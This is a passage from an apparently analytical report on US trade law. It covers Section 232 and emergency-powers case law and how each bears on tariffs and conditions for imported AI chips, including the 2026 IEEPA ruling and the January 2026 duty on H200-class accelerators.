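Carter's petrol fee tested that limit four years later. The scheme put a fee of $4.62 on each barrel of imported crude. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Oil Import Fee Disapproval Resolution* (1980), the Energy Department was to give importers "entitlements" worth as much as the fees they had paid. Refiners then had to buy an entitlement for every barrel of petrol they made, whether the crude was domestic or imported. They could pass the cost on to drivers, so all petrol would cost about ten cents more a gallon while imported crude would cost no more than before.

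On 13 May 1980, two days before refiners could start passing on the cost, Judge Aubrey Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the programme in *Independent Gasoline Marketers Council v. Duncan*. Relying on the warning in *Algonquin*, he found the programme's effect on imports too remote because it would reduce them only slightly, it used broad controls on domestic goods to do so, and Congress had so far refused to let the President discourage petrol use with a levy. The government also cited a 1973 law on oil allocation, but Robinson found that officials had not followed its procedures.

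The estimates supported the first reason. The administration expected the programme to save 100,000 barrels a day by the end of 1980, and the Congressional Budget Office expected 80,000, either of which was about 1% of the fuel that cars and trucks used. The Senate Finance Committee voted 14 to 4 to disapprove the programme, which it regarded as effectively a tax. Carter had said he would drop the fee if Congress raised the petrol tax by the same ten cents.

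*Duncan* has limited weight as a precedent. Congress abolished the fee before an appeals court could rule, so the case remains one trial judge's decision and does not bind the Court of International Trade. Even so, the executive branch took it seriously. The Justice Department's *The President's Power to Impose a Fee on Imported Oil* (1982) advised the Reagan administration that a direct fee of $2 a barrel on imported oil would survive in court. But Theodore Olson, who signed the opinion, warned that the President's authority becomes "increasingly suspect" as a measure's burden moves from imported articles to domestic products. He also advised against justifying a fee by the money it would raise, even if the money went to fill the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, because a court might conclude that the President was not really trying to adjust imports.

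Under *Algonquin* and *Duncan*, a rough test for controls on compute is whether the burden falls directly on the imported article. A duty on an AI accelerator at the border passes easily. A reporting rule for every large data centre, wherever its chips came from, would look much more like Carter's petrol fee, which the court in *Duncan* struck down, especially if the rule left the volume of chip imports unchanged.

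### Challenging the finding of a threat

Most importers would rather dispute the claim that their goods endanger national security, but *USP Holdings* (2022) shows how little room they have to do so. Five American steel importers, which had each paid between $500,000 and nearly $35 million in duties, argued that a "threat" must be imminent, that Commerce lacked substantial evidence of one, and that the President had to set an end date for the tariffs.

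In *USP Holdings, Inc. v. United States*, the Federal Circuit ruled for the government but held that importers may challenge Commerce's threat finding in court. The trade court had held that Commerce's report was only advice, which no court could review. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the President has no power to act under Section 232 until Commerce finds a threat. Importers must sue Commerce and Customs, since the law that gives the trade court its jurisdiction does not allow suits against the President.

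Court review of Section 232 measures is very limited. Judges normally set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", for instance if the agency ignored important evidence or did not explain itself. The Federal Circuit held that this standard does not apply to Commerce's finding. The Secretary and the President answer the same question, whether there is a threat, and courts can check the President's answer only for compliance with the statute. The judges therefore reviewed the Secretary's answer the same way, relying on a 1940 Supreme Court case about tariffs. An importer can argue that Commerce asked the wrong legal question, but not that it weighed the evidence badly.

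The judges also rejected the importers' legal arguments. They saw no requirement that a threat be imminent, because the factors Congress listed in Section 232 concern the long-term health of domestic industries. They also found no limit on how long a measure may last. The importers then asked the Supreme Court to require arbitrary-and-capricious review (Fed Circuit Blog, *USP Holdings, Inc. v. United States*), but the Court did not take the case.

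The ruling also affects reports that Commerce has not published. When nail importers objected that the government would not put updated import figures into the court record, the Federal Circuit rejected the objection because the law did not require the Secretary to make a formal decision on those figures. But Congress does require the original threat report, and the President's power depends on it. An importer who paid a duty based on an unpublished report would therefore have a much better argument for seeing it, at least to check that Commerce applied the right legal test. The steel cases did not settle whether importers can see an unpublished report, because the government had published the steel report.

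### Changes after the deadline

In the steel case, President Trump met the 90-day and 15-day deadlines in March 2018. That August, he doubled the duty on Turkish steel to 50% without a new investigation. Importers sued, and the Court of International Trade ruled for them. It held that the President had acted too late and had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by singling out Turkey without a rational reason.

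In *Transpacific Steel LLC v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit overturned both rulings, with one judge dissenting. The majority read the phrase "nature and duration of the action" to cover a plan that the President announces on time and then adjusts. The March proclamation had announced such a plan. In it, the President told Commerce to keep monitoring imports and warned that a generous deal with one country might mean higher duties on others. The August increase also served the original goal of getting American mills to run at 80% of capacity.

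On equal protection, the court asked only whether the President could have had a rational reason for choosing Turkey. According to the law firm Barnes Richardson, the importers argued that the real motive was hostility to Turkey. But the judges thought it was enough that Turkey was one of the largest exporters of steel to the United States.

*PrimeSource Building Products, Inc. v. United States* (2023) took the same reasoning further. In January 2020, nearly two years after Commerce's steel report, President Trump extended the 25% duty to nails, staples, tacks and some other products made of steel. Foreign mills had been selling steel to foreign nail makers, whose nails then entered the United States without the duty, and American mills were losing customers. Two groups of importers won in the trade court because the deadline had passed, but the Federal Circuit reversed. Section 232 lets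 the President act on an article "and its derivatives", and the judges saw no reason to limit this power to the first proclamation. Commerce did not have to investigate nails separately. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 October 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Section 232 Steel Appeal* (2023).

These rulings make Section 232 more flexible for chips, which change much faster than steel. A president who announces a semiconductor plan on time can later raise the tariff rate or add new kinds of servers without another 270-day investigation.

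In *Transpacific* and *PrimeSource*, the Federal Circuit left open the possibility that a finding or goal could become too stale for the President to rely on, although it saw no sign of that in either case. A finding about chips could go stale sooner, because the American packaging plants due to open from 2028 would undercut part of Commerce's argument.

The other open question is what counts as a derivative. The second Trump administration has applied the aluminium duty to canned beer. Harrell (2026), in *Are Trump's "Fallback" Tariffs Legal?*, points out that no court has defined the term, and suggests that importers could ask courts to require that a derivative contain a minimum share of the taxed material. One dictionary sense of "derivative" is a substance that can be derived from another, which does not describe canned beer. The government would have a much easier case with a server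 full of AI accelerators, since customers buy the machine for its chips.

### The delegation argument

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may delegate its power to tax imports to the President only if it gives him an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a flexible tariff. The American Institute for International Steel, a trade group for steel importers, argued that Section 232 fails this test because it lets the President tax almost any import at any rate for as long as he likes.

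The Supreme Court had already rejected a version of this argument in *Algonquin*. Justice Marshall wrote that the President could not act without a finding of a threat, could do only what was needed to remove it, and had to consider the factors Congress listed. In *American Institute for International Steel v. United States* (2020), the Federal Circuit held that *Algonquin* settled the matter, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In the trade court, Judge Gary Katzmann had accepted that *Algonquin* was binding but doubted the result, asking what would count as excessive delegation if Section 232 did not.

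Later cases have made it harder to say whether Section 232 delegates too much power to the President. In *PrimeSource*, the Federal Circuit reasoned that the deadlines Congress added in 1988 narrowed the President's power, making the statute even less vulnerable to a nondelegation challenge than when the Supreme Court upheld it in *Algonquin* in 1976. But the same opinion held that those deadlines did not stop the President from extending steel tariffs to nails two years later. Under *USP Holdings*, courts also may not weigh the evidence for the Secretary's finding of a national security threat, which Justice Marshall treated as a safeguard in *Algonquin*. The government would answer that the nondelegation doctrine concerns what Congress wrote, not how strictly judges enforce it. That is a fair reading of the precedents, but only the Supreme Court can reconsider them.

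### Why most challenges fail

The *Maple Leaf* test excludes complaints about evidence and policy. The steel importers had real complaints of this kind, since the Pentagon had said that it needed only a small share of American steel and the tariffs fell on close allies. Their arguments about deadlines, imminence and duration did raise legal questions, but the judges read the open wording of Section 232 in the President's favour.

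The petrol sellers in *Duncan* had an easier task than most challengers because they could point to a visible flaw in the programme's design without having to deny that dependence on foreign oil was dangerous. They could also point to Congress's refusal to create a similar levy. Challengers rarely have both arguments. A president who taxes an imported article after a finding about that article will normally win, even if the finding is unconvincing.

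### Deference after Loper Bright

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Court ended that practice in 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now use their independent judgement to find the statute's best reading.

On one view, the *Maple Leaf* test cannot survive *Loper Bright* in its present form, because a judge who asks only whether the President's reading is clearly wrong is still deferring to him on a question of law. Harrell argues that importers can use *Loper Bright* to ask courts to disregard the deferential precedents of the 1980s. He made the point about Section 122, but the Federal Circuit uses the same test for Section 232. If the argument succeeded, importers would need to show only that their reading of the statute was better than the President's.

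On the other view, *Loper Bright* changes little, because the Federal Circuit was already interpreting Section 232 independently. In *Transpacific*, three years before *Loper Bright*, the majority said it was adopting the "best reading" of the text. In *PrimeSource*, the court reviewed the trade court's interpretation afresh. Congress also left the choice of action to "the judgment of the President", and *Loper Bright* accepts that a statute can give officials discretion within limits that courts enforce. *Loper Bright* also interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, and the President is not an agency under that Act.

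Courts have ruled both for and against the government on tariffs imposed under neighbouring statutes. In *HMTX Industries LLC v. United States* (2025), decided more than a year after *Loper Bright*, the Federal Circuit upheld two later rounds of Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods. In May 2026, a divided Court of International Trade struck down the Section 122 surcharge, which President Trump had imposed after the Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs, because it exceeded his authority. Allen, Dvoretzky and colleagues (2026) describe the ruling's fate as uncertain in *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs*. No president had used Section 122 before, so the judges had no earlier rulings on its conditions, whereas Section 232 has fifty years of case law.

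The second view seems stronger for ordinary Section 232 duties. *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, while most of the deference in these cases concerns facts and policy, such as whether imports are a threat and how high a duty should be. The rule that courts do not review a president's discretionary judgments comes from Supreme Court cases that *Loper Bright* did not overrule. In its ruling on the emergency tariffs, the Court again disclaimed any special competence in economics or foreign affairs.

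The outcome of a close case about wording could still depend on whether the court rejects only interpretations that are "clearly wrong" or any that are "not the best reading". Canned beer and the drug-pricing agreements are possible examples. A rule that made chip imports conditional on how the buyer trains AI models would also rely on a debatable reading of "adjust the imports", so officials designing one cannot safely assume that a court will accept any plausible interpretation.

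### Lawsuits over exclusions and refunds

Two of the Section 232 disputes that reached the trade court in 2026 concerned how officials ran the duties, not whether the President could impose them. On 23 February the court upheld Commerce's refusal of certain requests to exclude steel and aluminium products. *US CIT sustains Commerce's 232 exclusion denials in major victory for Trump* (Dress, 2026) says the decision could discourage similar suits. On 15 April the court ordered Customs and BIS to sit for depositions in an importer's suit for refunds of Section 232 duties, according to *Section 232 exclusions* on the law blog International Trade Insights.

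These suits are narrower than a challenge to the tariffs themselves, but they avoid much of the deference that courts give the President. Commerce, not the President, decides exclusion requests, so an importer can demand the reasons that judges normally expect from an agency. Harrell sees a similar opportunity for legal challenges in the "inclusions" process, through which companies ask Commerce to add products to the list of taxed derivatives. If officials had to decide which data centres met a safety condition, every refusal could lead to a similar suit.

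A successful challenge may help only the company that brought it. In the Section 122 case, 24 states and a small group of businesses sued, as CBS News reported, but the court gave relief to just three importers. Everyone else kept paying the 10% surcharge. The Federal Circuit then put the judgment on hold while it considered the government's appeal, according to Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026).

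## The 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs and what emergency powers still allow

A Section 232 duty requires a Commerce investigation first, which can take nine months. Under IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers law, a president needs only to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, so for most of 2025 it looked like the fastest way to impose a tariff on any import. The administration chose to exempt chips and servers from the broadest of its emergency tariffs, but it read the Act as allowing tariffs on any product at any rate.

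In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs. The ruling left in place the powers that presidents had used under the Act for half a century to ban, block and license foreign transactions. Those powers matter more than tariffs for controlling compute.

### Tariffs by declaration

President Trump had declared two emergencies, one over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and one over "large and persistent" trade deficits. For the drugs he set duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. For the deficits he set a duty of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. In about a week in April 2025, the deficit duty on Chinese goods rose from 34% to 84% to 125%, bringing the total on most of them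 to 145%.

Five small businesses and 12 states sued over the tariffs in the Court of International Trade, and two other businesses sued in a federal district court in Washington. The Federal Circuit ruled against the tariffs because they were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration", which left room for a smaller emergency tariff with an end date. Four of its judges would have held that IEEPA allows no tariffs at all. The Supreme Court took that position, so a modest, temporary IEEPA duty on AI accelerators would be as unlawful as the 145% rate.

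The justices also ordered the dismissal of the Washington case, because only the trade court can hear suits that arise from tariff laws. The trade court also has exclusive jurisdiction over embargoes, except those imposed to protect public health or safety. A challenge to a chip import ban that officials justified on safety grounds might therefore start in a district court, before judges who rarely see trade cases.

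### Why "regulate" does not include "tax"

IEEPA lists nine things the President may do to the import or export of property in which a foreigner has an interest, among them to investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit it. The government relied on "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, found no tariff power there, for several reasons:

- The list of powers is long and specific, yet it does not mention tariffs or duties, which Congress names when it delegates them.
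- The government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may regulate the trading of securities, may not tax it.
- The same verbs apply to exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On the government's reading, part of IEEPA would be unconstitutional.
- The other verbs cover ways to sanction foreigners or control Americans who deal with them. None of them raises revenue.

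The government's most intuitive argument was that a president who may prohibit imports must also be able to tax them, which is a milder step. Roberts answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from IEEPA's other powers, because importers pay them into the Treasury. Under IEEPA, a president may therefore be able to stop a shipment of servers at the border but may not let it in for a 1% fee. This looks odd from a regulator's point of view, but it makes more sense as a rule about which branch of government may raise money.

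Past practice also supported the challengers, since no president before 2025 had used IEEPA to impose a tariff. The nearest precedent was President Nixon's 10% surcharge on imports in 1971. Nixon did not cite IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act, when he imposed the surcharge, but government lawyers later relied on that Act to defend it in court. An appeals court accepted the argument in *Yoshida* in 1975, but Roberts thought one cautious ruling from a specialised court was not enough to show what Congress meant by "regulate" when it passed IEEPA two years later.

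### How the justices divided

Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined Roberts's reading of the text. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part that relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. Roberts thought the doctrine applied with special force to the power to tax. To show the stakes, he noted that the government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, compared with the $430 billion cost of the student-loan relief that the Court struck down in 2023.

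Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Jackson added that the committee reports on IEEPA showed Congress wanted to let presidents freeze and control foreign property. Gorsuch agreed with the result but complained that the three justices had read broad statutes generously in cases about a vaccine mandate and student debt, then read IEEPA narrowly.

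Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented. He argued that a tariff "regulates" imports in the plain sense of controlling them by rule, and that since the founding people had understood the power to regulate foreign commerce to include tariffs. Congress passed IEEPA shortly after *Yoshida* and *Algonquin*, the 1976 case on oil licence fees, so in his view its members would have expected "regulate" to cover tariffs. He thought this made the authorisation clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine, and that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs anyway.

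This division matters for any IEEPA rule on compute that is not a tariff. The statute's text plainly covers prohibitions and licences, so a challenger might need the major questions doctrine to win, and few justices showed support for that in the 2026 opinions. Kavanaugh and the justices who joined him would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs. Kagan and those who joined her saw no need for it even against the largest tariffs in decades. Roberts, writing for three justices, rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs but left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". A president who used IEEPA to license ordinary domestic AI training would have a much weaker legal case, because that would resemble the domestic mandates the Court has struck down.

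### The contrast with Section 232

The government had cited *Algonquin* to argue that if "adjust the imports" in Section 232 covers licence fees, "regulate" in IEEPA should cover tariffs. The Supreme Court gave two reasons to treat the statutes differently. First, Section 232 let the President take "such action" as "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and IEEPA has no such wording. Second, another subsection of Section 232 mentions a "duty or other import restriction", which makes it natural to read duties into the President's power.

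All six justices in the majority joined that passage, so it is the Court's clearest statement that Section 232 covers ordinary duties and not only the licence fees at issue in 1976. The justices quoted the wording in force at the time of *Algonquin*, which Congress rewrote in 1988, but the current version still leaves the choice of action to the President's judgment. In a footnote that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts added that Section 232 requires an investigation and a finding before the President can act.

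The Court also described *Algonquin* as a "limited" holding and declined to extend it. This does not weaken the legal basis for a duty on chips, but *Algonquin* will now offer less support for a novel Section 232 measure, such as a rule about what happens inside a data centre.

### What an emergency order could still do to chips

The Court did not try to define the outer limits of the power to "regulate" importation, but Roberts gave examples of proper uses, including a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a prohibition on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. The Act also allows the President to work through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". A ban on certain chips, or a conditional licence for them, therefore fits the text far better than a tariff does.

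The Court found that none of IEEPA's powers includes raising revenue, so calling a charge on accelerators a licence fee would not make it lawful under the statute. A small fee that only covered the cost of processing applications would raise a different question, which the Court did not settle.

The government can still use IEEPA to take away a duty exemption. After the Supreme Court's decision, the trade court upheld an emergency order that ended duty-free entry for low-value parcels, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*. The duties importers now owe on those parcels come from other laws. By the same reasoning, a president might be able to withdraw other duty relief in an emergency, if the underlying tariff is valid.

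There is also a long precedent for using emergency powers to regulate advanced technology. The old export control statute lapsed in 2001, and until Congress passed ECRA in 2018, presidents used IEEPA to keep licensing exports of computers and chip-making equipment, renewing the same emergency every year.

Several limits in IEEPA would still restrict a rule about frontier compute:

- **The threat must come from abroad.** It must be "unusual and extraordinary" and originate wholly or largely outside the United States. Theft of model weights by a foreign government would qualify. An accident at an American laboratory would not.
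- **A foreigner must have an interest in the property.** An accelerator that TSMC is shipping from Taiwan probably meets this test. It is much harder to see a foreign interest once an American company owns the chip outright and uses it for its own work.
- **Information is exempt.** The President may not use IEEPA to regulate the exchange of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could raise it against an IEEPA rule on publishing model weights, though it would have less force for hardware.

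Emergency measures can also last a long time. An emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, which takes only a notice. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one against the President's wishes.

### Three programmes that touch AI

Three existing programmes show how far IEEPA goes without tariffs. Commerce's rules on information technology supply chains come closest to an import condition. The rules, which rest on an emergency that President Trump declared in 2019, let the department prohibit or set conditions on transactions in technology supplied by companies controlled by a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. In June 2024 Commerce used them to bar the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

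A rule on connected cars followed in January 2025. It bans certain Chinese and Russian software starting with model year 2027 and the related hardware starting with model year 2030, and carmakers and importers must file declarations that they comply. Commerce proposed something similar for drones that month but withdrew it a year later, after the Federal Communications Commission had restricted foreign drones under its own law.

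The car rule has most of what a safety condition for chips would need, including a technical definition, a declaration and a procedure for exceptions, but it covers only products linked to an adversary. Commerce could probably use the same framework to keep Huawei's AI accelerators or Chinese-made server components out of American data centres, but it could not use the framework for Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, which are nearly all of the frontier compute that the United States imports. The President would need to declare a new emergency, with a different explanation of the threat, to cover those chips.

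The second programme deals with cloud computing, where no goods cross a border. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on a 2021 order about foreign hackers and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office, which removed the instruction behind the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. Two years after the proposal, Commerce had still not finalised it. The rule would have let officials see who is using the chips, which customs data does not show.

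Limits on investment in Chinese AI have gone further. A Treasury rule in force since 2 January 2025 prohibits Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and requires them to report investments at lower compute levels. Treasury issued the rule under an emergency that President Biden declared in 2023. In December 2025 Congress made the programme permanent law through the annual defence act and gave Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations. The cloud proposal had no such support in Congress and stalled.

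### Replacing the tariffs

President Trump responded to the ruling on the day it came out, with the 10% surcharge under Section 122, which took effect four days later. The Supreme Court had expected something of the kind. Kavanaugh's dissent suggested that the President could impose most or all of the same tariffs under other laws, and Roberts replied in a footnote that each of those laws has its own preconditions and limits, and that the Court would not speculate about them. The limits differ a good deal:

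| Law | What must come first | Cap on the charge | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | No tariff allowed | One year, renewable by notice |
| Section 122 | Serious international payments problem | 15% | 150 days unless Congress extends it |
| Section 301 | Investigation of a foreign practice, with consultations | No fixed cap | Four years, unless a domestic beneficiary asks for it to continue |
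| Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 | Finding that a country discriminates against American trade | 50% | None |

Congress wrote Section 122 with Nixon's surcharge in mind. It applies when the United States has "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, and in *The State of Oregon v. United States* (2026) the Court of International Trade had to decide what "balance-of-payments deficits" meant in 1974. Two of the three judges held that the term referred to the liquidity, official settlements and basic balances, three measures that economists used at the time. The President's proclamation had instead cited the trade deficit, the current account deficit and the country's net debt to foreigners, and on 7 May the majority ruled the President's surcharge unlawful.

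Judge Stanceu dissented, finding nothing in the text or its history that limited the phrase to those three measures, which the government no longer publishes. Gibson Dunn's *Section 122 Global Tariffs Invalidated by the Court of International Trade* (2026) points out that the judges could not simply follow the IEEPA ruling, because Section 122 expressly authorises a surcharge "in the form of duties". The majority said it did not rely on the major questions doctrine, although Allen and colleagues note that it read the statute with the separation of powers in mind.

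The government had made its own position harder to defend. In 2025, when it was defending the IEEPA tariffs, it told the Federal Circuit that Section 122 had no obvious application because trade deficits are different from balance-of-payments deficits. A separate panel of the trade court had treated a trade deficit that year as the kind of problem Section 122 covers, so both sides could quote something from the earlier case.

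The Federal Circuit put the ruling on hold on 11 June. It concluded that the government was likely to win but did not interpret Section 122 itself, according to TaxProf Blog. In *Section 122 Tariff Remains in Place Following Appeals Court Ruling* (2026), Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg expected the appeal to outlast the surcharge, which was due to end on 24 July. The appeal now matters mainly for refunds. Since the hold, the importers have urged the appeals court to uphold the judgment, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

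The administration had always meant Section 122 as a bridge to Section 301, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trade Court Invalidating Section 122 Tariff* (2026). In early March the United States Trade Representative opened two Section 301 investigations, into forced labour and into excess manufacturing capacity, which Holland & Knight (2026) expected to finish before the Section 122 surcharge lapsed. The forced-labour tariffs began on 24 July, the day the surcharge was due to end. In *25 US states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs*, Ma (2026) reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that they add 10% or 12.5% to most goods from 60 economies, which supply 99.4% of American imports by the suing states' count.

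Small businesses sued the same day, arguing that the President was reimposing duties the Supreme Court had already ruled illegal (South China Morning Post, *US small businesses sue Trump administration over new 'forced labour' tariffs*, 2026). One of them, the spice importer Burlap & Barrel, had also won the Section 122 case. The 25 states that sued in August argue that the Trade Representative rushed the investigations, skipped the required consultations with each country, and never explained why economies with very different labour policies should face nearly the same rate. Trade court judges heard the case on 30 September (Knauth, *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs*, 2026), and the businesses have since filed a further brief.

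The states' argument is serious, but Section 301 has survived procedural challenges before. In *HMTX*, the suit over the older tariffs on Chinese goods, the trade court agreed that the government had not properly answered public comments, then let it supply the missing reasons afterwards. The Federal Circuit accepted those reasons (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Section 301 Tariffs on Imports from China Upheld Again*), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (Diamond 2026, *CIT Issues Order Addressing China Section 301 Cases*). The government cannot fix a measure this way when it lacks statutory power, as it did with the IEEPA tariffs.

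### What survives a change of statute

The administration has based the general tariff on three laws in a single year. The usual rate stayed near 10%, while the official reason changed from trade deficits to payments problems to forced labour. By late October a suit was also under way against separate Section 338 tariffs on Canadian goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Losing in court reduced the administration's flexibility somewhat, especially its power to change rates overnight, but importers never had more than a few days without a general tariff.

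A flat percentage tariff is easier to move between statutes than a safety condition on chips would be, because customs officers collect it the same way whatever the reason for it. Section 122 allows only surcharges and quotas, and it requires "broad and uniform" coverage of products, so a measure aimed only at accelerators would fit badly even for 150 days. Section 301 could reach chips, and the United States has charged 50% on Chinese semiconductors under it since January 2025. But a Section 301 measure must respond to a foreign government's conduct, so poor security at an American data centre would not justify one on Taiwanese chips.

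If a court struck down a condition that rested on Section 232, the government could probably replace the duty within months but might have to abandon the condition. Officials could reissue a ban or a licence requirement under another statute, but only after rewriting it to address foreign threats (under IEEPA) or exports (under ECRA).

Refunds also work differently for charges than for conditions. After the IEEPA ruling, the trade court ordered refunds for every importer that had paid, including those that never sued. The government is contesting that order at the Federal Circuit, arguing that Supreme Court precedent bars universal relief, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. The companies reply that the trade court has nationwide authority over trade law, according to Law360's *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds*.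 Meanwhile, Customs is paying refunds through an electronic system, and it cleared nearly 16 million more imports for refunds in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*.

An importer can get an unlawful duty back, with interest, because customs has a record of what it paid. If officials wrongly refused a cloud company a chip licence and it had to delay a data centre for a year, it would have no such record and usually could not claim compensation from anyone. It would therefore have a strong reason to ask a court to block the rule before it took effect.

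## How the January 2026 duty on AI chips works

President Trump imposed the duty on AI chips in Proclamation 11002 on 14 January 2026, and Customs began charging it the next day. The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs did not affect the duty, which was imposed under Section 232. Most people who use the chips in the United States are exempt, so the duty is paid mainly by Nvidia and AMD on chips that pass through the country on their way to China. An export licence rule that took effect the same day as the duty requires those chips to pass through the United States.

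### The investigation and the two-phase plan

Commerce opened its investigation on 1 April 2025 and sent the President its report on 22 December, five days before the 270-day deadline. It had not released the report when the duty began, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The main public account of the findings is therefore the summary in the proclamation, printed in the Federal Register.

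Most of the findings resemble those on steel. Radar, missile guidance and all 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure depend on chips, and American factories cannot make enough to meet projected defence needs or commercial demand.

In a finding specific to AI, Commerce concluded that imports of AI chips threaten national security when they do not contribute to "the buildout of the United States technology supply chain". Under that wording, whether a chip is a threat depends on what the importer does with it. The steel finding had no such condition, because foreign steel took business from American mills no matter who bought it.

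Commerce recommended a plan in two phases. The first combined trade talks with an immediate 25% duty on what the proclamation calls "a very narrow category" of chips. The second, after the talks, would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with an offset for companies that invest in American chip production. The President adopted the first phase but promised only to consider the second. Under the Federal Circuit's steel rulings, he could probably add the second phase later without a new investigation.

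### Two windows around two chips

An import owes the duty only if it meets three tests. It must fall under one of the three server and parts codes. It must be, or contain, a logic chip inside one of two performance windows. And the importer must not have an exempt use for it. The windows are:

- TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes a second (GB/s);
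- TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with memory bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s.

By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, so it falls within the first window. Nvidia's datasheet also lists 3,958 trillion operations a second for sparse arithmetic, which the formula excludes. Using that figure would double the TPP and put the chip outside both windows.

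AMD's MI325X performs about 2,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 20,900, and its bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. That puts it inside the second window. Three other chips, again by their makers' figures, fall outside both:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | First window |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Second window |
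| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Outside: memory too slow |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | Outside: memory too slow |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Outside: too fast |

The windows are so narrow that they nearly single out two products. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, the White House fact sheet issued with the proclamation, gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The duty does not apply to the H100, which has the same processing speed as the H200 and differs mainly in its memory. It also does not apply to Blackwell chips, which are far more useful for training frontier models.

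The importer of a Blackwell server would owe nothing even without the data-centre exemption, because the server is outside both windows. This complicates the usual account, given by both Hsiao and Stan, that the exemption keeps the duty off the AI build-out. Ending the exemption would tax H200 and MI325X machines and little else, unless the President also widened the windows. Stan cites an estimate by the CCIA, the technology trade group, that removing the exemption would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. A loss that large seems plausible only if the duty covered data-centre hardware in general.

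### The end-use exemptions

The annex to the proclamation gives each exempt use its own tariff heading, from 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09:

- **Data centres.** A "U.S. data center" is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation.
- **Repairs and replacements** performed in the United States.
- **Research and development** in the United States involving these chips. The definition covers systematic study aimed at knowledge or at a recognised need, and also the systematic use of knowledge to produce useful "materials, devices, services or methods".
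- **Startups.** The annex borrows the definition of an "emerging growth company" from securities law, which mainly means a company with annual revenue below $1.235 billion.
- **Consumer electronics** outside data centres, including gaming, personal computing, workstations and cars.
- **Civil industrial uses** outside data centres, such as factory robotics.
- **Public sector uses**, which the annex does not define.

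The Commerce Secretary can also exempt any other use that strengthens the American technology supply chain or the domestic manufacture of goods containing chips. This lets the department add exemptions without a new proclamation.

The data-centre threshold of 100 megawatts is high, enough to run roughly 70,000 H200s if each accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The annex does not specify whether load from machines that replace old ones counts as "new", or how soon after import the facility must reach that level.

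White & Case thinks the duty is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country, which is right for the largest buyers, but the exemptions' definitions leave out some mid-sized ones. If a cloud company with revenue of $2 billion rents out H200s from a 40-megawatt site, the site is too small for the first exemption and the company's revenue is too high for the startup one. The company could try the research exemption, since training a customer's model arguably applies knowledge to produce a useful service. Otherwise it owes 25% of the value of the whole server, not only of the chips inside. Free trade agreements provide no exemption, so the duty also applies to servers from Mexico.

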